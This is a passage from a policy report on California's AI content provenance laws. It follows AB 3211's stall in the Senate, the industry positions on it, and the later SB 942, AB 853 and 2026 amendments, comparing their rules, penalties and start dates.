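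In the letter, TechNet and its partners also raised a new objection. They feared that companies would have to give the Department of Technology full test reports, which could help attackers if leaked. They asked for a confidentiality clause, an exemption from the state's public records law and permission to redact sensitive details. The August text protected trade secrets, but its security exception covered only reports to universities.

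This objection was sound, and a few sentences in the bill could have addressed it. The coalition's request to wait for federal standards was much harder to accommodate, because Wicks and CITED would have had to give up the bill for that year.

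## Company support, the stalled Senate vote and the later laws

TechNet and its partners restated their opposition on 26 August, but they no longer spoke for the whole industry, because OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft had all come out in favor of the bill.

### When the companies came in, and why

The Senate's floor analyses, which CalMatters reproduces, place the change within a period of about ten days. The list of supporters that staff verified on 15 August has sixteen names and includes none of the three companies. The 25 August list has nineteen, adding OpenAI, Adobe and the watermarking company Digimarc. The amendments that cut the bill down came between the two lists, on 22 and 23 August.

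The timing suggests that the amendments persuaded OpenAI and Adobe to support the bill. But the lists of supporters are only a rough guide to when a company came to support it. Digimarc appeared on them late, though its chief executive had vouched for the technology before an Assembly committee in April.

Microsoft is on neither list. The evidence for its support is a letter that, according to TechRepublic, TechCrunch saw. TechRepublic asked Microsoft for comment but printed none. The letter may have arrived after staff closed the list, or Microsoft may never have registered a position with the Senate.

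OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave the company's reasons in a letter to Wicks that Reuters saw. He wrote that new technology and standards could help people understand where content came from, and that this mattered especially in an election year (Tong, *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content*). Anne Perkins, Adobe's director of policy and government relations, told TechRepublic that Adobe had given technical advice on the bill and that it "allows good actors to be trusted", which is much the same point the coalition had made as a criticism.

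All three companies also had a commercial interest. Adobe and Microsoft belonged to C2PA, and OpenAI was already attaching C2PA records to its images. The August text allowed content to be marked with metadata, so the companies had already done much of what it required of AI developers. It would also have made large platforms read such records, which are much more useful if somebody displays them. The heaviest remaining duties fell on those platforms, which were not the main business of OpenAI or Adobe. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn and Bing, had more to lose. These interests don't make the companies' stated reasons insincere.

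In the same weeks, OpenAI was opposing SB 1047, a much better-known California bill that would have required developers to safety-test some of their AI models. Two former employees wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that OpenAI was fighting even "extremely light-touch requirements", most of which it claimed to meet voluntarily. OpenAI said they had mischaracterized its position. The company may have backed AB 3211 and fought SB 1047 because AB 3211 would cost it less, but the bills dealt with different dangers, so its position on one is weak evidence of its motives on the other.

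The software trade association BSA (2024), to which Adobe and Microsoft belong, objected to the March text of the bill in a letter to the chair of the Assembly privacy committee on 9 April. According to TechRepublic, the letter complained that the bill covered too much content, made companies provide tools for verifying watermarks, and had an "unworkable" notification and reporting system. Some outlets attributed the word "unworkable" to Adobe and Microsoft themselves and applied it to the whole bill.

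By late August, the amendments had largely met two of these complaints. The bill no longer covered text, and the Senate's summary of the new version doesn't mention a system for reporting flaws. The bill still required companies to provide a verification tool. BSA isn't on the Senate's August lists of supporters and opponents, so the companies' support didn't openly contradict their trade group's final position.

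### The votes, the cost and the inactive file

The Assembly's 62–0 vote in May looks more enthusiastic than it was, because 18 of the 80 members didn't vote. In the Senate the bill met some open resistance, all of it from Republicans:

- The Judiciary Committee passed it 8–2 on 18 June.
- The Governmental Organization Committee passed it 10–2 on 25 June.
- The Appropriations Committee passed it 4–2 on 15 August, with the minimum number of votes for a committee of seven.

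Senator Josh Becker, who cast one of the four votes in Appropriations, had his own bill on marking AI content, SB 942, before the legislature that year.

The Appropriations Committee's staff had warned that the bill could cost the Department of Technology "tens of millions of dollars annually", but the department's itemized request was for $1.6 million in the first year and $3.1 million a year after that, mostly for twelve permanent staff. The department worried that it couldn't match private salaries and might need consultants at two or three times the cost. Replacing all twelve people at triple the cost would have brought the total to about $7.3 million a year, and the committee's staff didn't explain why their estimate was higher.

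The estimate was also out of date by the end of August. Staff had made it for the June text, which required the department to write regulations and gave it access to a shared database of fingerprints. Amendments later removed both provisions, but the floor analyses repeated the estimate unchanged.

The bill then needed 21 votes in the full Senate. Because the Senate had changed it, it also needed a second vote in the Assembly before the session ended on 31 August. Neither vote took place. On the last day of the session, Senator Gonzalez asked to move the bill to the inactive file.

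The official history gives no reason for the decision, and the California Legislature's 2025 analysis of the follow-up bill, AB 853, says only that AB 3211 "died on the Senate Floor". Neither document quotes Wicks, Gonzalez or CITED on the decision. Gonzalez's involvement may not explain it either. Wicks, as an Assembly member, could not make the request on the Senate floor, and the Senate majority leader, then Gonzalez, often handles such motions for others.

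Several explanations for the stalled vote fit the known facts, but they are conjecture. The bill may have run out of time, since its text was settled only eight days before the deadline. It may have lacked the votes, given the coalition's opposition and the narrow margin in Appropriations. The cost estimate may also have deterred some senators, although the Appropriations Committee already had that estimate when it passed the bill.

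SB 942, which the legislature passed that year, may also have mattered. If both bills had become law, AI companies would have had to follow two sets of marking rules with different wording and penalties. Becker's vote is a reason to doubt that the two authors were working against each other, but other senators may have thought one such law was enough for the time being.

TechNet and its partners wrote on 26 August that they looked forward to continuing the work "next year". They may already have expected the bill to fail, or the phrase may have been a routine courtesy to a legislator they would have to deal with again.

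### What became law instead

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, covered only the first part of AB 3211's plan. It applied to companies whose generative AI systems had more than 1 million monthly visitors or users, and it had three main requirements for images, video and audio:

- **A hidden mark** ("latent disclosure") giving the company's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier.
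- **A visible label** ("manifest disclosure") that users could choose to add.
- **A free detection tool** with which anyone could check whether content came from the company's system.

SB 942 required the hidden mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. This wording was stricter than "difficult to remove or disassociate" in AB 3211's last version, and closer to the "maximally indelible" standard that Wicks had given up. SB 942 did not cover platforms or cameras.

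Wicks took those up again in 2025 with AB 853, and CITED was again a sponsor. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which Newsom signed on 13 October, requires large platforms to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, show users that it exists and let them inspect it. Platforms may not knowingly remove this data. Websites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that doesn't add the required marks. Makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must build in marking and turn it on by default, as far as technically feasible.

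| | AB 3211, last version | SB 942 and AB 853, as of October 2025 | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any that can make realistic content | Those with over 1 million monthly users | Any that the public can use in California |
| Platforms covered | Over 2 million unique monthly California users | Over 2 million unique monthly users | No change |
| Content without marks | Label "unknown provenance" | Show whether provenance data is available | No change |
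| Recording devices | Optional marks, with updates for older devices where feasible | Marks on by default, only for devices first produced from 2028 | No change |
| Penalty per violation | Up to $100,000 if intentional or grossly negligent, otherwise up to $25,000 | $5,000, with each day a separate violation | The same, plus $50,000 for falsely claiming an exemption |
| Enforcement | Department of Technology | Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels | No change |
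| Start | 1 July 2026 | AI companies August 2026, platforms and download sites January 2027, devices January 2028 | Changes for AI companies from 30 September 2026 |

In some ways the new law goes further than AB 3211 would have. Its platform threshold no longer specifies California users, so read literally, it counts users anywhere. Platforms must show marks from cameras as well as AI systems, which closes the gap that had weakened the case for marking real photographs. The law also revives marking by default, an idea from the April 2024 version of AB 3211.

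The penalties are clearer and much smaller. AB 3211 never defined a violation. Under the new law, a platform that breaks one rule every day for a year owes $1.825 million, or about seven minutes of Meta's revenue at its 2023 rate. (The daily count covers AI companies, platforms and device makers but leaves out download sites, so it's unclear how a court would count their violations.)

AB 3211's rules on adversarial testing and platform transparency reports did not return. Because no test reports would go to the state, the coalition's last new objection, about leaks, no longer applied. Enforcement also looked cheaper. The California Legislature's floor analysis estimated Department of Justice costs at about $1 million or less, plus unknown court costs.

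### Who supported AB 853

The lists of supporters and opponents are shorter for AB 853 than for AB 3211. In September 2025 the supporters were CITED, Consumer Reports, Tech Oversight California, TechEquity Action, Transparency Coalition.ai and Truepic, a company that sells provenance technology. OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft were on neither list, although the bill was closer to what C2PA's members were building than any version of AB 3211 had been. They may have felt less need to take a position because SB 942 had settled most of their duties.

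TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill, as they had opposed AB 3211. The Consumer Technology Association, California Civil Liberties Advocacy and the Recording Industry Association of America also opposed it. The Consumer Technology Association argued that the bill "attempts to legislate before the tools for compliance are widely available". The California Chamber of Commerce, NetChoice and Oakland Privacy did not appear among the opponents this time.

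AB 853 also shrank late in the session. The July version would have covered web browsers and advertising networks, banned tools designed mainly to remove marks, and required cameras to show when they were adding one. None of this is in the final law, and amendments on 5 September removed several duties of platforms and device makers. The Assembly had passed the bill 58–2 in June, and the Senate Judiciary Committee passed it 11–0 in July, whereas some Republicans on that committee had voted against AB 3211. AB 853 became law in 2025 despite opposition from TechNet and its allies, though it was a smaller bill than AB 3211 and had a later start date.

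### The 2026 amendments

Becker's SB 1000 rewrote the rules for AI companies before most of the law had taken effect. Becker sponsored the bill as well as writing it, so CITED was, unusually, commenting on someone else's provenance bill. In June 2026 CITED's position was "support if amended", according to the California Legislature's analysis. CITED welcomed the removal of the 1 million user threshold, which would make every developer of a public system responsible for marking, but it had two objections.

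The first concerned "minor modifications". SB 1000 doesn't require a mark if an AI tool only crops a picture, resizes it or adjusts its colors. There is a good case for this exception, since a phone that used AI to sharpen photographs could otherwise mark all of them as altered. But cropping can also mislead viewers badly, for example by making a nearly empty rally look full when only the front row is left.

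CITED also objected to dropping the visible label, which it called "the most accessible way a consumer can quickly discern" where content came from. Becker argued that visible labels imply that everything without one is authentic, which is a real problem. But the law had only required companies to offer users the option of a label, and someone trying to deceive people would never have chosen it. Dropping the requirement therefore does little to weaken protection against deepfakes and mostly takes a convenience away from honest users.

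CITED lost on both points. The final text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), keeps the exception for minor modifications and does not require a visible label. CITED did get the wider coverage, and the law no longer exempts "interactive experiences", a vaguely worded category that the group had complained about. SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately.

TechNet's position in June was also "support if amended", for nearly opposite reasons. It praised the bill for putting hidden marks ahead of "unfeasible manifest labeling requirements", and asked it to exempt business customers, which the final text doesn't do. It also complained that AI companies would have to police the businesses that license their systems, and it got some relief on that point. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that a company that learns a licensee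 has broken the marking can now send a notice instead of ending the license. No organization had registered opposition to the bill by June, a big change from 2024.

Removing the threshold may have a large effect on open-source AI. With the threshold in place, a website offering small image generators for download could argue that the marking rules didn't apply to those generators. From January 2027, it cannot knowingly offer any publicly available generator that doesn't add marks, which is close to the rule in AB 3211's June version. The surrounding software often adds the mark, rather than the downloadable model, so websites may struggle to tell which systems comply, though the word "knowingly" gives them some protection.

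Wicks's own bill that year, AB 2713, made a smaller change. AB 853 had let platforms meet the inspection rule by allowing users to download content with its provenance data attached. Copyright owners told Wicks privately that this would encourage piracy, according to the California Legislature's April analysis. This may also be why the Recording Industry Association had opposed AB 853. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), lets users download the provenance data without the content. It also bars platforms from knowingly stripping the data from content that users download. The Assembly gave final approval 78–0, and Newsom signed the bill on the same day as SB 1000.

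### The law since August 2026

California's AI transparency law took effect on August 2, 2026, the same day as the European Union's transparency rules. AB 853 says that the act "shall become operative on August 2, 2026", and *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (Piedmont Exedra) gives the same date. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026) and *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) incorrectly give August 1.

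Becker's release quotes the three academics who chaired the European working group on marking and detection. They wrote that the California law had been "instrumental" in helping them define and negotiate their own rules. CITED had said in 2024 that it modeled AB 3211 on the European rules, so by their account California law later influenced European rules in turn. A senator's press release is likely to include favorable quotes, but this one is some evidence for CITED's claim that a California law could matter beyond the state.

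There is much less evidence on how well the law works. The release includes no compliance figures and no mention of enforcement. The original rules for AI companies were in force for only about eight weeks before SB 1000 changed them. SB 1000 also blocks lawsuits over earlier conduct that the new rules allow. For example, a company can no longer be sued for failing to offer visible labels in August 2026.

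Most people will have noticed nothing so far, as Becker predicted, because the platform rules don't start until 1 January 2027. Someone who sees the picture of the flooded polling station in December 2026 has to guess which company's system might have made it and upload it to that company's tool. If the guess is wrong, the tool will probably find nothing. From January, large platforms will have to check for standard provenance data and show what they find. If the picture came from an open-source generator with the marking switched off, the platform will only have to show that no provenance data is available.
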